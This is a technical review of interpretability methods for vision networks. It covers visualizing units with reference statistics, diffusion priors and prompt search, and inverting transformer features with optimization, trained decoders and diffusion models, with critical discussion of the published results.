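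Relevance weighting is optional for class images, and it changes them a lot. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the unweighted version shows the whole mushroom, while the weighted version shows mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and what the network uses. They chose the unweighted version for their main class images, so the scores below are for the version they consider less faithful to the network.

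All the inner-neuron images in VITAL come from ResNet50. LRP needs changes to work well on attention layers, and the paper leaves those changes to future work. The evidence for VITAL on large ViTs therefore covers only class outputs.

### Automatic scores

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table also includes Plug-In Inversion, Ghiasi and colleagues' augmentation-based method, which uses no reference images. The rows for photographs show CLIP's accuracy on real images that the network itself classifies correctly.

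| Network | Images | Own network correct | CLIP correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | VITAL | 99.80% | 68.17% | 128 |
| | Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 15.70% | 274 |
| | MACO | 44.33% | 3.93% | 372 |
| | Photographs | | 64.78% | |
| ViT-L/32 | VITAL | 89.60% | 55.97% | 174 |
| | Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 38.47% | 270 |
| | MACO | 24.87% | 17.53% | 281 |
| | Photographs | | 65.83% | |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 59 |
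| | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.90% | 36 |
| | Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 17.53% | 242 |
| | MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 361 |
| | Photographs | | 69.11% | |

The FID values here are computed from ResNet50 features. The main paper describes its much larger values for the ViTs, such as 947 for MACO on ViT-L/16, as also computed from ResNet50 features, but the supplement lists them under the ViT's own features. The choice of features changes which method scores better on ViT-L/32. MACO does worse than the Fourier method with the ViT's own features but better with ResNet50's (281 against 332).

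The most impressive result is that CLIP recognizes more of VITAL's images for ViT-L/16 than of the real photographs. The optimization didn't use CLIP, so these images can't be noise that works only on the original network. VITAL also scores higher than Plug-In Inversion, a stronger competitor than MACO here, although on ViT-L/16 that method averaged over only two altered copies of the image per step instead of the 32 it can use.

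The high accuracy on the original network is less informative, at least for ResNet50. That network averages each channel of the last block over all positions, and its class scores are weighted sums of these averages. Sort matching preserves averages. In the three-patch example, both references and the target have a mean of 2. If the last block matches perfectly, every class score of the synthetic image equals the average of that score over the 50 references. Since the references are photographs of the intended class, that class will nearly always have the highest score.

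The published probabilities fit this explanation. ResNet50 gives VITAL's tiger image a probability of 0.861 for "tiger" and 0.138 for "tiger cat", compared with 0.863 and 0.136 for real tigers. DeepInversion, which optimizes the class score directly, reaches 0.998 for "tiger". The link between activation statistics and class scores is weaker in a ViT, where the scores depend on the CLS token.

The FID has a similar problem. It compares the means and covariances of a network's features on synthetic and real images. For ResNet50, these features are the same channel averages that VITAL matches. Görgün and colleagues concede that the measure is "aligned with our objective". The FID is a fairer test for the ViTs, because VITAL doesn't use ResNet50 to make their images.

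Synthetic images for 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 were compared with the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. One of the two measures, the AUC, is the probability that a random synthetic image activates the neuron more than a random photograph from this set. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's images thus activate a neuron about as much as its top examples do, as one would expect after matching the statistics of top examples. The other two methods explicitly maximize the activation, so it is odd that their images activate neurons so much less than the photographs do. This may reflect the settings more than the methods, because their random crops lower the response to the whole image.

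### A strong prior without a generator

VITAL doesn't train or use a generative model, which Görgün and colleagues present as an advantage over methods based on GANs or autoencoders. It is an advantage, but the reference photographs also make it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network.

VITAL drops the unit's response s(x) from the usual objective and minimizes only a penalty, the distance from the references. Zhou and colleagues still classify it, along with MACO, as activation maximization with regularization. They warn that images produced this way mix the meaning of the unit with the biases of the regularizer. The warning applies even more to VITAL, because its objective represents the unit only through the penalty.

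Without relevance weighting, VITAL does not use the class output when it generates a class image. If the final weights for "white shark" and "goldfish" were swapped, VITAL would still produce a shark from photographs labelled "white shark". The image is useful for showing how the earlier layers respond to sharks, but it isn't evidence about what raises the shark score.

VITAL's statistics depend on the unit, whereas MACO uses the same average spectrum for every unit. They are also detailed. In ViT-L/16, each token has 1,024 numbers, so five layers with 196 patches each give 5 × 1,024 × 196 = 1,003,520 target values for an image with 150,528 pixel values. Many of these targets overlap, and the optimizer matches them only approximately, but they are still a strong prior, made up of measurements rather than another model's trained weights.

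VITAL inherits the main weakness of top examples, since any grass in the lawn mower photographs becomes part of the target whether or not the unit uses it. Relevance weighting is meant to fix this, so the weighted images are better for finding out what the unit uses.

### Changing the references

The paper's best reply to this objection is a set of experiments that vary the reference photographs. All of them use ResNet50.

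| References | Own network correct | CLIP correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 training photographs | 99.47% | 57.60% | 40 |
| 50 training photographs | 99.90% | 66.62% | 59 |
| 100 training photographs | 99.77% | 65.67% | 59 |
| Photographs from the test set | 99.27% | 61.63% | 66 |
| 5 photographs from outside the class added | 99.97% | 61.03% | 73 |
| 10 added | 99.83% | 56.20% | 87 |
| 20 added | 99.93% | 47.30% | 113 |

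The test-set result rules out the possibility that VITAL works only because the network has memorized the reference photographs. CLIP's accuracy drops by five percentage points but stays far above MACO's 12.87%. VITAL also works beyond ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, CLIP recognized 78.30% of VITAL's images, compared with 85.47% of the real ones. About 50 reference images are enough, and the method still works if a few of them are wrong.

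However, the corrupted references also show how much the picture depends on the photographs. With 20 outsiders, CLIP's accuracy falls by 19 points, while the network's own accuracy doesn't change, as expected from the averaging argument. If the outsiders come from many different classes, none of those classes gains much, and the intended class keeps the highest average score. The picture gets steadily worse even though the unit and the network's confidence in its class stay the same.

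Görgün and colleagues also divided the training photographs of three classes into ten clusters each and made an image from each cluster, using its photographs as references. The images landed in different parts of the class in the network's last feature layer, so the same class output can yield ten different images depending on the references. The images are diverse, as the paper argues, but their diversity comes from the photographs. In a preliminary test, references chosen without regard to the class or the neuron's activation gave incoherent images.

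The network does have some influence on the images. With ViT-L/32, VITAL produced no clear scorpion or water snake, although the references were photographs of those animals. Either the matched layers do not preserve enough information about these animals, or the optimization failed.

A more direct test would keep the references fixed and replace the network with an untrained one. Earlier work on textures suggests that the untrained network would still reproduce part of the image. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, filled a VGG network with random weights and optimized noise until the correlations between its channels matched those of a reference texture. The results were nearly indistinguishable from the original. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional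 Networks with Random Filters*, needed only one layer of random filters, and they mention that deeper random networks sometimes reproduced the reference exactly.

Both studies matched one reference at a time and included the correlations between channels, while VITAL averages over 50 photographs and treats each channel separately, so an untrained ViT would be unlikely to produce a recognizable shark. It might well produce the right colours and surface textures. If so, those parts of a VITAL picture would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

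## Inverting the features of a large vision transformer

VITAL takes its target from 50 photographs, while feature inversion takes it from a single photograph's activations at some layer. Good reconstructions should all reproduce the details that the layer records precisely, but they can differ in the details that it doesn't.

If an inversion recovers a detail that the prior could not have supplied, the layer's features contain that detail, although later layers may not use it. A missing detail is harder to interpret, because either the network discarded it or the inversion method failed to recover it. In large transformers, failure of the inversion method is often the cause.

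### How much a layer could keep

In ViT-Base, a 16-pixel colour patch and its token both have 768 numbers. The first projection multiplies the patch by a square matrix, so one can recover the patch exactly unless that matrix is singular. The later blocks add their output to the tokens, so the architecture doesn't force them to overwrite anything. Wider models can have more numbers per token than values per patch. DINOv2-giant, for example, uses 1,536 numbers for the 588 values of a 14-pixel patch. ViT-B/32 maps 3,072 pixel values to 768 numbers, so it loses information in the first projection.

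A single embedding must lose far more information, since the CLS token has only 768 numbers for the whole image. The network is a continuous function, and any continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one gives some different inputs the same output. Some different images therefore have exactly the same CLS token, regardless of training.

The count only sets a limit on what a trained network keeps. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) found that the exact inverse of ViT's patch projection exists but is ill-conditioned, so it magnifies small errors. For instance, if the projection shrinks some pixel pattern 1,000-fold, the inverse turns an error of 0.001 in the token into an error of 1 in the pixels. They used a small trained network instead of the exact inverse.

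Photographs, however, can be described with fewer numbers than their count of pixel values suggests. Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, analysed 2.57 million patches of 14 by 14 pixels and found that 21 of the 588 directions covered 95% of the variance. For the features that DINOv2-Base computes from the same patches, reaching 95% took 594 of 768 directions. A method with built-in information about which patterns are common in photographs can therefore rebuild a convincing patch from very few numbers, which is why priors matter so much in what follows.

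### Layer, tokens and distance

Inverting features by optimization requires choosing which activations to match. Matching the CLS token at some layer shows what the model's summary of the image contains at that layer, and matching all the patch tokens shows what the layer as a whole contains. One can also match only the keys or the register tokens.

The usual distance is the squared difference between activations, which works badly if a few tokens have very large norms. If one token's norm is ten times that of the others, a 10% error in it adds as much to the distance as replacing an ordinary token with zeros. The optimizer then mainly reduces the outlier's error. Rescaling every token to the same norm solves this, but discards one number per token, its original norm.

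One can also choose a different distance to leave out some of the image's information. Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2022), in *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer*, compared the keys of every pair of patches and matched the resulting table of similarities instead of the keys. The table preserves the layout of the scene and the parts of objects but drops much of their appearance, such as a zebra's stripes.

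The image also needs a prior. Fel and colleagues used MACO to invert the second-to-last layer of a ViT. They think the resulting images keep the meaning of the originals and omit what the network had discarded, but they show only a few examples. MACO is also an awkward choice for inversion because its fixed spectrum excludes the original photograph, even if the layer recorded every pixel. A detail may therefore be missing because of this constraint, not because the network discarded it. Direct Ascent Synthesis, which Fort and Whitaker used on CLIP embeddings, does not have this problem because it excludes no image.

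### The deep image prior

Most inversions of transformers by optimization use the deep image prior, a method by Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky. The image is the output of an untrained convolutional network F that receives fixed random noise z, and the optimizer changes the weights θ of this network:

> minimize over θ:  ‖Φ(F_θ(z)) − Φ(x₀)‖²

F has never processed a photograph, so it contains no information about dogs or sharks. But it applies the same filters everywhere and builds the image from coarse to fine, so a small change in its weights tends to change broad or repeated structures. Many weights must change together to produce pixel noise, which takes many more steps. Like the Fourier weights, F's structure mostly affects which images the optimizer reaches first.

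Tumanyan and colleagues applied the method to DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, after finding that optimizing pixels directly did not give meaningful images. Inverting CLS tokens from early layers gave local texture, and inverting those from deeper layers gave recognizable parts of objects. When they repeated an inversion, the same parts came back, but stretched, flipped or in different places. If the runs match the target equally well, this is good evidence that the token does not determine the layout.

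Inverting the keys of the last layer recovered the original image. This was surprising because earlier work had used these keys as high-level descriptors. A layer can evidently encode which pixels belong to a leg and also retain the leg's appearance.

Calvo-González and Fleuret inverted the CLS and register tokens of DINOv2 over 20,000 steps, gradually reducing the noise they added. Inverting the CLS token of a dog photograph gave the right texture and subject but the wrong pose and position. Inverting the registers preserved slightly more of the layout but also misplaced objects. The loss of pose and position fits DINOv2's training, which encourages the CLS token to stay the same when the image is cropped or flipped.

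### DINOv2-giant and CLIP ViT-L/14

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) ran the most extensive test on large models in *Readout Representation*. They used 64 ImageNet photographs and several sizes of DINOv2 and CLIP, up to DINOv2-giant and CLIP ViT-L/14. They inverted four layers of each network, spaced a quarter of the depth apart, using the deep image prior and 10,000 steps per image. They avoided GANs and diffusion models because those could introduce biases from their own training data.

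Before inverting the features, they also added random noise to them. They measured the damage by the correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the original and the noisy features. To reach a distance c, the variance of the noise must be

> σ² ≈ Var(h) · (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

where Var(h) is the variance of the features. At c = 0.7, the noise has ten times the variance of the features. Even so, reconstructions from the lower layers of VGG19, an older CNN, stayed within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original image. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 showed a similar pattern, as did the lower layers of CLIP.

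Onoo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Real images occupy only a thin surface in feature space, and random noise mostly points away from that surface, so the closest point on it hardly moves. The deep image prior also helps, because it removes noise by itself. When they removed the vision network and added the noise to the pixels, the method still recovered images up to an average distance of 0.32. The limit for the first layer of VGG19 was 0.81, so the prior can't explain that result. For a deeper layer, however, the limit was only 0.40, with a large spread between images. They ran these checks only on VGG19, so it is unclear how much of the transformers' tolerance to noise comes from the prior.

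The method was unstable on CLIP. Reconstructions from ViT-L/14 often came out as a single uniform colour, at several depths.

### Lost information or a failed search

CLIP retains more information about an image than a colour, even where inversion fails. The failures also affect early layers, where ViT-L/14 has done little processing and has 1,024 numbers for each patch of 588 pixel values. Information missing from an early layer can't reappear later, yet CLIP's final output is good enough to match photographs with captions.

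The final distance between the activations can show whether a uniform image results from the layer or the optimizer. If the target features contain no added noise, the original photograph has a distance of exactly zero. A uniform image that also reached zero would prove that the layer cannot distinguish the photograph from that image. If the uniform image has a large distance, the optimizer got stuck, and the result is not evidence about the layer. Starting again from a blurred copy of the photograph also helps. If the optimizer removes the blur, the layer contained the detail and the first search failed to recover it.

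One plausible cause is that high-norm tokens dominate the squared error in CLIP. Another is that the learning rate, which was the same for all the vision models, doesn't suit CLIP. Either would be a problem with the inversion method rather than with how much information about the image CLIP's features retain.

### Why trained decoders blur

A trained decoder, like the one that Dosovitskiy and Brox built for CNNs, avoids the search. Its training usually minimizes the squared error between the image x and the decoder's output g(h), where h stands for the features. For all the images that share the same features, the average error splits into two parts:

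> average of ‖x − g(h)‖² = ‖g(h) − mean(x)‖² + spread of x around mean(x)

The decoder does not affect the second part. It makes the first part zero by outputting the mean of all the images that fit the features.

Suppose a layer records that a black area meets a white one but leaves ten equally likely positions for the edge. The mean of the possible images is a smooth ramp across those ten positions. A sharp edge at any single position would look better but have a larger expected error. With an ideal decoder, the width of the blur therefore shows how uncertain the position is.

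A weak decoder also produces blur. To test for this, Rathjens and colleagues trained some of the vision networks further, adding a reward for making their features easy to decode. As the reward increased, the reconstructions became sharper and the networks got worse at their original tasks. The decoders could produce sharp images when the features contained the detail, so at least part of the original blur came from the features.

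A layer can lose information without the reconstruction becoming blurry. The mean is taken over the training photographs, so if nearly every stop sign in them is red, a decoder will produce a crisp red sign even from features that contain no colour information.

### Modular inverse networks

Training a separate decoder for every layer takes a lot of compute. Rathjens and colleagues instead train a small inverse module for each stage of the network, which only has to reproduce the previous stage's activations. To get an image from a deep layer, they run the modules one after another. If a network has p parameters in n equal stages, and each decoder mirrors the part it inverts, separate decoders have p(n + 1)/2 parameters in total, while the modules have p.

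They applied this to four networks. ViT-B/16 and DeiT III share an architecture but were trained differently. Swin merges neighbouring patches between its stages, so it has fewer and wider tokens towards the end. DETR detects objects by passing the output of a CNN, ResNet-50, through a transformer encoder and decoder. The modular approach cut the number of parameters from 358 million to 96 million for DETR and from 149 million to 87 million for Swin. It made almost no difference for ViT, which has only two stages.

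The table compares the modules with decoders trained end to end. SSIM measures structural similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The second column, calculated from the layer sizes, is the number of activations divided by the number of pixel values. The last column is the share of reconstructions that the original network classifies correctly.

| Layer | Activations per pixel value | SSIM, modular | SSIM, end to end | Accuracy, modular / end to end |
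|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, patch projection | 1.0 | 0.97 | same | 84% |
| ViT, last block | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 60% / 60% |
| DeiT III, last block | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 67% / 67% |
| Swin, stage 2 | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 81% / 80% |
| Swin, stage 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 66% / 49% |
| Swin, stage 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 46% / 17% |
| DETR, encoder | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.45 | |
| DETR, decoder | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.41 | |

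For Swin, reconstruction quality falls as the number of activations shrinks. The last block of ViT has as many activations as the image has pixel values, yet its reconstructions are only about as good as those from Swin's third stage. So the number of activations limits how much of the image can be recovered, but ViT's last block keeps much less than that limit allows.

The end-to-end decoders match the original pixels at least as well as the modular ones, but for Swin's later stages the modular images are much easier for the network to classify. Rathjens and colleagues explain that an end-to-end decoder fills gaps with the average of many images, which looks grey and blurry. In their account, a module instead fills gaps with an average of features, which the next module can turn into plausible content.

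This explanation makes sense, but it implies that modular images are no longer the average of the images that fit the features. From DETR's decoder onwards, their pixel error was larger than that of the average training image, which is a structureless grey. The additional content may be meaningful, but some of it comes from the modules, so the end-to-end decoder is better for interpreting blur as uncertainty.

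### Colour and shape in DETR and ViT

Rathjens and colleagues then used their modules to compare how the networks process images. They recoloured single objects and reconstructed the images from each network's features. ViT's reconstructions kept the new colours throughout. In DETR's, a green stop sign had turned red and a grey giraffe yellow by the end of the transformer decoder. Shapes also changed, with a horse facing the other way and a person with a tie now wearing a suit.

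They conclude that DETR transforms objects into prototypes. But the reconstructed images would look the same if DETR only discarded colour and the inverse modules filled in typical colours. They got the same colour shifts when they trained the inverse module for DETR's CNN with two other measures of image error, which rules out squared error as the cause. However, every version learned from the same photographs, and so learned the same typical colours. There is better evidence that DETR discards colour, because recolouring whole images left its detection performance unchanged but lowered ViT's accuracy.

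In another test, they replaced 20% of the tokens with identical noise. In ViT, the damage stayed in the corresponding patches, even when the noise had passed through all the blocks. This agrees with Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that patch tokens in ViTs stay mostly local. In DETR, plausible content filled the gaps.

To find out why the two networks differ, they retrained DETR as a classifier, which changed little, and then removed the last blocks of its CNN, which made the reconstructions much more faithful. They conclude that the CNN's abstract features push the transformer towards prototypes. But removing the blocks also increased the number of activations entering the transformer, which may explain part of the improvement. For a 224-pixel image, the full CNN supplies 49 tokens of 256 numbers each (12,544 numbers), while the shortest version supplies 784 tokens (200,704 numbers).

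The modules can also help trace errors. The researchers judged that the object visibly faded from the reconstructions in 92 of 100 cases where DETR missed it, and that the features of the wrong class became stronger in 97 of 100 false detections. They made these judgements by eye, knowing the outcome, so the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

### Comparing encoders by reconstruction

Vision networks can be compared by how well a decoder reconstructs images from their features, if the decoder and its training stay the same. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder with four transformer blocks and some upsampling layers on 115,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. They rescaled every token to the same length to suppress outliers, and inverted only the last layer of each network.

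Their main comparison is between SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, and its successor SigLIP2, which has the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of the image and keep its features consistent across views. The researchers scored each reconstruction by how similar its embedding was to the original image's, using embeddings from CLIP and from SigLIP2. On both measures, SigLIP2's reconstructions were closer to the originals than SigLIP's at all four resolutions tested, from 224 to 512 pixels.

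SigLIP2's additional training tasks, which depend on the image itself, are a likely reason, although it also learned from captions in more languages. The statistical tests treat each photograph as a separate observation, so they establish a difference between two trained decoders. Repeating the training could change the size of that difference. Comparing embeddings is also a lenient measure, since a reconstruction can score well with the right subject but the wrong details.

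Higher resolution also helped, even though the number of activations per pixel value stayed the same. This makes the wider ranking harder to interpret. SAM, a segmentation model that takes 1,024-pixel images, and SigLIP2 at 512 pixels both did well, while most of the CLIP models received only 224-pixel images.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also changed the features before decoding them. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels, and computed the rotation that best maps the original tokens to the new ones. When they applied this rotation to every token of a new photograph, the reconstruction had red and blue swapped. The features evidently contain colour in a form that a single matrix can change. A similar matrix for colouring black-and-white photographs worked well only for things like grass, sky and skin, whose colours are predictable. Here the colour came from the photographs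 used to fit the matrix.

A decoder's learned prior becomes obvious on unfamiliar images. Calvo-González and Fleuret used an existing decoder trained on ImageNet to invert DINOv2. It recovers colours accurately for ImageNet photographs, but on frames from a simulated robot task, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, it reproduced the layout and got the colours wrong. Its training also included a GAN loss and a perceptual loss, which reward realistic detail, so a sharp image from such a decoder is not evidence that the features determine the detail.

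### Inversion with a diffusion model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, go further and search only among images that a diffusion model can generate. Their model is similar to Stable Diffusion 2.1. The optimizer adjusts the noise v from which the model generates an image D(v):

> minimize over v:  ‖Φ(D(v)) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λ · TV(D(v))

TV stands for total variation. At every step, they rescale v to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because the diffusion model takes noise with these statistics as input. Each inversion takes 1,500 steps.

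They aim to attack privacy. If a phone sends intermediate features to a server, an attacker may want to reconstruct the user's photograph, and does not care whether a detail comes from the features or from the diffusion model.

They compared the method with optimizing the pixels directly and with a search that used only the diffusion model's final decoder. The table shows the average SSIM over 100 ImageNet photographs for a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet.

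| Method | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Decoder only | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Full diffusion model | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

At layer 5, optimizing the pixels fails almost completely, but the diffusion model recovers something very close to the original image. Although a diffusion model can generate a dog without information from the layer, it can't guess the structure of a particular photograph this well. The layer must therefore contain that information, which pixel optimization missed and the strong prior helped reveal.

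At layer 8, the diffusion method failed too, with an SSIM of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures in deep layers to the loss of critical information. I'm not convinced, because Rathjens and colleagues trained end-to-end decoders that reached 0.64 and 0.70 from the last of twelve blocks in networks of the same size. The weights differ, but it seems more likely that the search failed.

Adding a short description of the background to the prompt, such as "blue sky" or "snow", raised the SSIM at layer 8 from 0.02 to 0.56. This may not be a successful inversion, because the snow may have come from the prompt. The prompt may also have helped the search find details that the layer did contain, and the score can't distinguish between the two explanations. An inaccurate prompt did not help. For a ResNet-18, the description "yellow pickup park along the road" gave a truck with the wrong shape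 and position.

A conditional diffusion model can also replace the search. *FeatInv* (2025) trains one to generate images directly from a feature map. The model learns a range of possible images instead of their average, so it can generate several samples for the same features. Each sample can be sharp, and the differences between them indicate what the features do not determine, at least among images like those in the model's training data.

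### Which method to use

The choice depends on whether one wants to know what a layer contains, what it leaves open, or what the original photograph looked like.

| Question | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does this layer contain a certain detail of the photograph? | Optimization with the deep image prior, matching all patch tokens | If the detail is missing, whether the activations match closely |
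| What does a single embedding leave open? | Several runs of the same optimization with different noise | Whether all the runs match equally well |
| How does the information change with depth, or between networks? | Decoders trained end to end with squared error | Same training data, decoder size and image resolution |
| At which stage does an object change or disappear? | Modular inverse networks | Whether an end-to-end decoder gives the same result |
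| What range of photographs fits these features? | Samples from a conditional diffusion model | Whether the photograph resembles the training data |
| What did the original photograph look like? | Search with a diffusion model | Which details the prompt or the model could have supplied |

A useful check with any inversion method is to change the detail in the photograph and invert it again. If a green stop sign is reconstructed as green, the layer encodes its colour. If it is reconstructed as red, the colour came from somewhere else, so a red reconstruction of an ordinary stop sign is not evidence that the layer encodes the sign's colour.

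## What a generative prior adds to the picture

When Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model to invert features, they could compare the result with the original photograph. Feature visualization has no original, so if the picture for a dog detector includes a lawn, it may be there because the unit responds to lawns or because the generator tends to put dogs on them.

Researchers have combined generators with activation maximization in three ways. They search for a code that the generator turns into an image, search for a text prompt, or use the gradient of a unit's activation to steer a diffusion model as it generates the image.

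### Searching a generator's codes

Nguyen and colleagues used a generator G that turns the activations of one CaffeNet layer back into an image. During training, G had to reproduce each photograph's pixels and its CaffeNet activations. It also had to fool a second network that tried to tell its images from real photographs, which is the idea behind generative adversarial networks (GANs). To visualize a unit, the optimizer searches for a code y:

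> maximize over y:  s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The weight λ is only 0.005. Clipping each entry of the code to the range it takes for real photographs substantially improved the pictures.

The choice of generator affects the composition. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers typically produced highly repeated fragments, while codes from its fully connected layers produced much more coherent objects. The network under study was CaffeNet both times, so the difference came from the generator and its code. The generator also produced poor human and animal faces, so an unclear picture for a face detector may only reflect this weakness. The pictures for GoogLeNet and ResNet were worse, but the generator was trained to invert CaffeNet, so this is not evidence that those networks have less coherent units.

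Sometimes the added content could come from either the unit's preferences or the generator. For one unit that responds to television screens, the synthesized images showed people on the screens. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the unit also responds to people on TV. They may be right, but the generator might have added the people because screens in photographs often show them. They did check more generally whether their images reflect the network being visualized, by testing networks trained on altered photographs.

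### Searching for a prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for the prompt whose images activate a unit most on average:

> maximize over t:  average over z of s(G(z, t))

Here z is the starting noise and t is a "soft prompt", a short list of vectors in the space where the text encoder represents words, though they don't have to match any real word. The method draws new noise at every optimization step, because a prompt optimized for one z tends to work only for that z. It uses a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, since the gradient has to pass back through all of them.

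The objective has no penalty R because the generator G already makes the images realistic. Pennisi and colleagues criticize the GAN approach because its generator can only produce images like those it was trained on, which makes new biases hard to discover. A text-to-image model has the same limitation, although its training set is far larger and more varied.

The best examples are pictures in which the expected object is missing. For the "padlock" output of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, the images show a pattern of wood but no padlock. A text-to-image model can draw padlocks, so its prior doesn't explain why they are absent. The wood must raise the score by itself. Unexpected content is therefore better evidence about the unit than a padlock on a wooden door would be.

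Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words, so that a person can read the resulting prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Write a sentence with several blanks.
2. Let BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, fill them in. A few adjustable vectors in front of the sentence influence its choices.
3. Let Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draw the completed sentence.
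4. Measure the unit's response and adjust the vectors to increase it.

The gradient that reached the vectors was too weak for this to work well, so the researchers added a second objective, which trains BERT to repeat the words with the best average response so far. With several blanks, this raised the main score from about 12 to 75 out of 100. Much of the search therefore seems to consist of trying words and keeping the good ones.

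That score is the number of images, out of 100 per class, that activated the intended class, averaged over 30 ImageNet classes. For half of these classes, the classifier relies on core features of the object, and for the other half it relies on spurious features such as the background.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43 | 86 |
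| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

For classes with core features, the search barely improves on typing in the class name, so a picture of a tiger that activates the "tiger" output is weak evidence that the search used any information from the classifier. The 20-point gain for spurious features is more interesting because the class name alone often fails for them, although the results varied widely between classes.

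Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether bias in BERT or Stable Diffusion carries over to the results. They started the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and it still found features relevant to the right class. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the starting prompt. However, this experiment doesn't test the prior itself, because what Stable Diffusion has learned about tigers, including their usual background, is the same whichever word the search starts from.

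### The distribution closest to the prior

Prompts are limiting because a unit may respond to a texture or an arrangement of lines that no prompt describes well. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop the prompt and define the images they want directly.

Let p(x) be the probability that the generator assigns to image x. We want a new distribution q in which the average activation is at least m, but which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise:

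> KL(q‖p) = average over q of log( q(x) / p(x) )

The solution is the tilted distribution

> q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the tilt. To see why this is the closest distribution, take any other q and write q/p as (q/q_β) · (q_β/p). The logarithm of the second factor is βs(x) − log Z, so averaging over q gives

> KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · (average activation under q) − log Z

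If we choose β so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m, the last two terms add up to at least βm − log Z for every q that meets the requirement. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only if q is q_β. So q_β is closer to the prior than any other distribution that reaches the required activation.

For each attainable m above the average activation under the prior p, exactly one β gives an average activation of m, because the average rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the activation. If the average under p is already at least m, β is zero and the samples are ordinary output from the generator.

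The same equation implies that if the search only allows distributions that some prompt can produce, the best of them, q, is further from the prior than q_β by at least KL(q‖q_β). The equation doesn't determine how large this gap is for real features. The bound also applies to any other restricted generator, including a GAN.

### A unit that responds most to gratings

Suppose the generator can draw only three images. It draws a dog with probability 0.6, a cat with probability 0.399 and a striped grating with probability 0.001. The unit's activation is 3 for the dog, 1 for the cat and 5 for the grating, so the grating is what it responds to most. At β = 1, the three weights are

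> dog: 0.6 · e³ ≈ 12.05
>
> cat: 0.399 · e¹ ≈ 1.08
>
> grating: 0.001 · e⁵ ≈ 0.15

Dividing each weight by their sum, 13.28, gives the shares in the second row of the table.

| β | Dog | Cat | Grating | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 2.20 |
| 1 | 90.7% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 2.86 |
| 3 | 59.7% | 0.1% | 40.2% | 3.80 |
| 5 | 2.7% | under 0.1% | 97.3% | 4.95 |

At β = 1, a researcher who looks at four samples has a 96% chance of seeing no grating and will probably conclude that the unit detects dogs. At β = 5, the same unit looks like a grating detector. The sampler works correctly in both cases, since the samples follow the formula.

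The grating overtakes the dog once its advantage in activation outweighs its disadvantage in the prior:

> β · (5 − 3) > log(0.6 / 0.001),  so β > 3.2

If gratings were a thousand times less likely still under the generator, the threshold would rise to about 6.7. If the generator couldn't produce gratings at all, no value of β would reveal them.

Top examples change more abruptly than samples from the tilted distribution. Keeping only images with an activation above 2 leaves 99.8% dogs, and raising the threshold to 4 leaves only gratings. The tilted distribution shifts gradually from dogs to gratings, so samples at several values of β can show both. A real example of such a shift is the feature whose pictures changed from a tennis court to a tennis ball as the activation rose.

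### Steering the diffusion model

Nobody can list all images and their probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the tilted distribution approximately with a method called EnergyDPS. At each denoising step, the diffusion model's current image x still contains noise, but the model can estimate the clean image x̂₀ that it is heading towards. The method runs the vision network on this estimate and nudges x to increase the activation:

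> x ← (ordinary denoising step) + ζβ · ∂s(x̂₀)/∂x

where ζ is a step size. No text is involved, and the diffusion model needs no extra training. A new unit only requires a new gradient.

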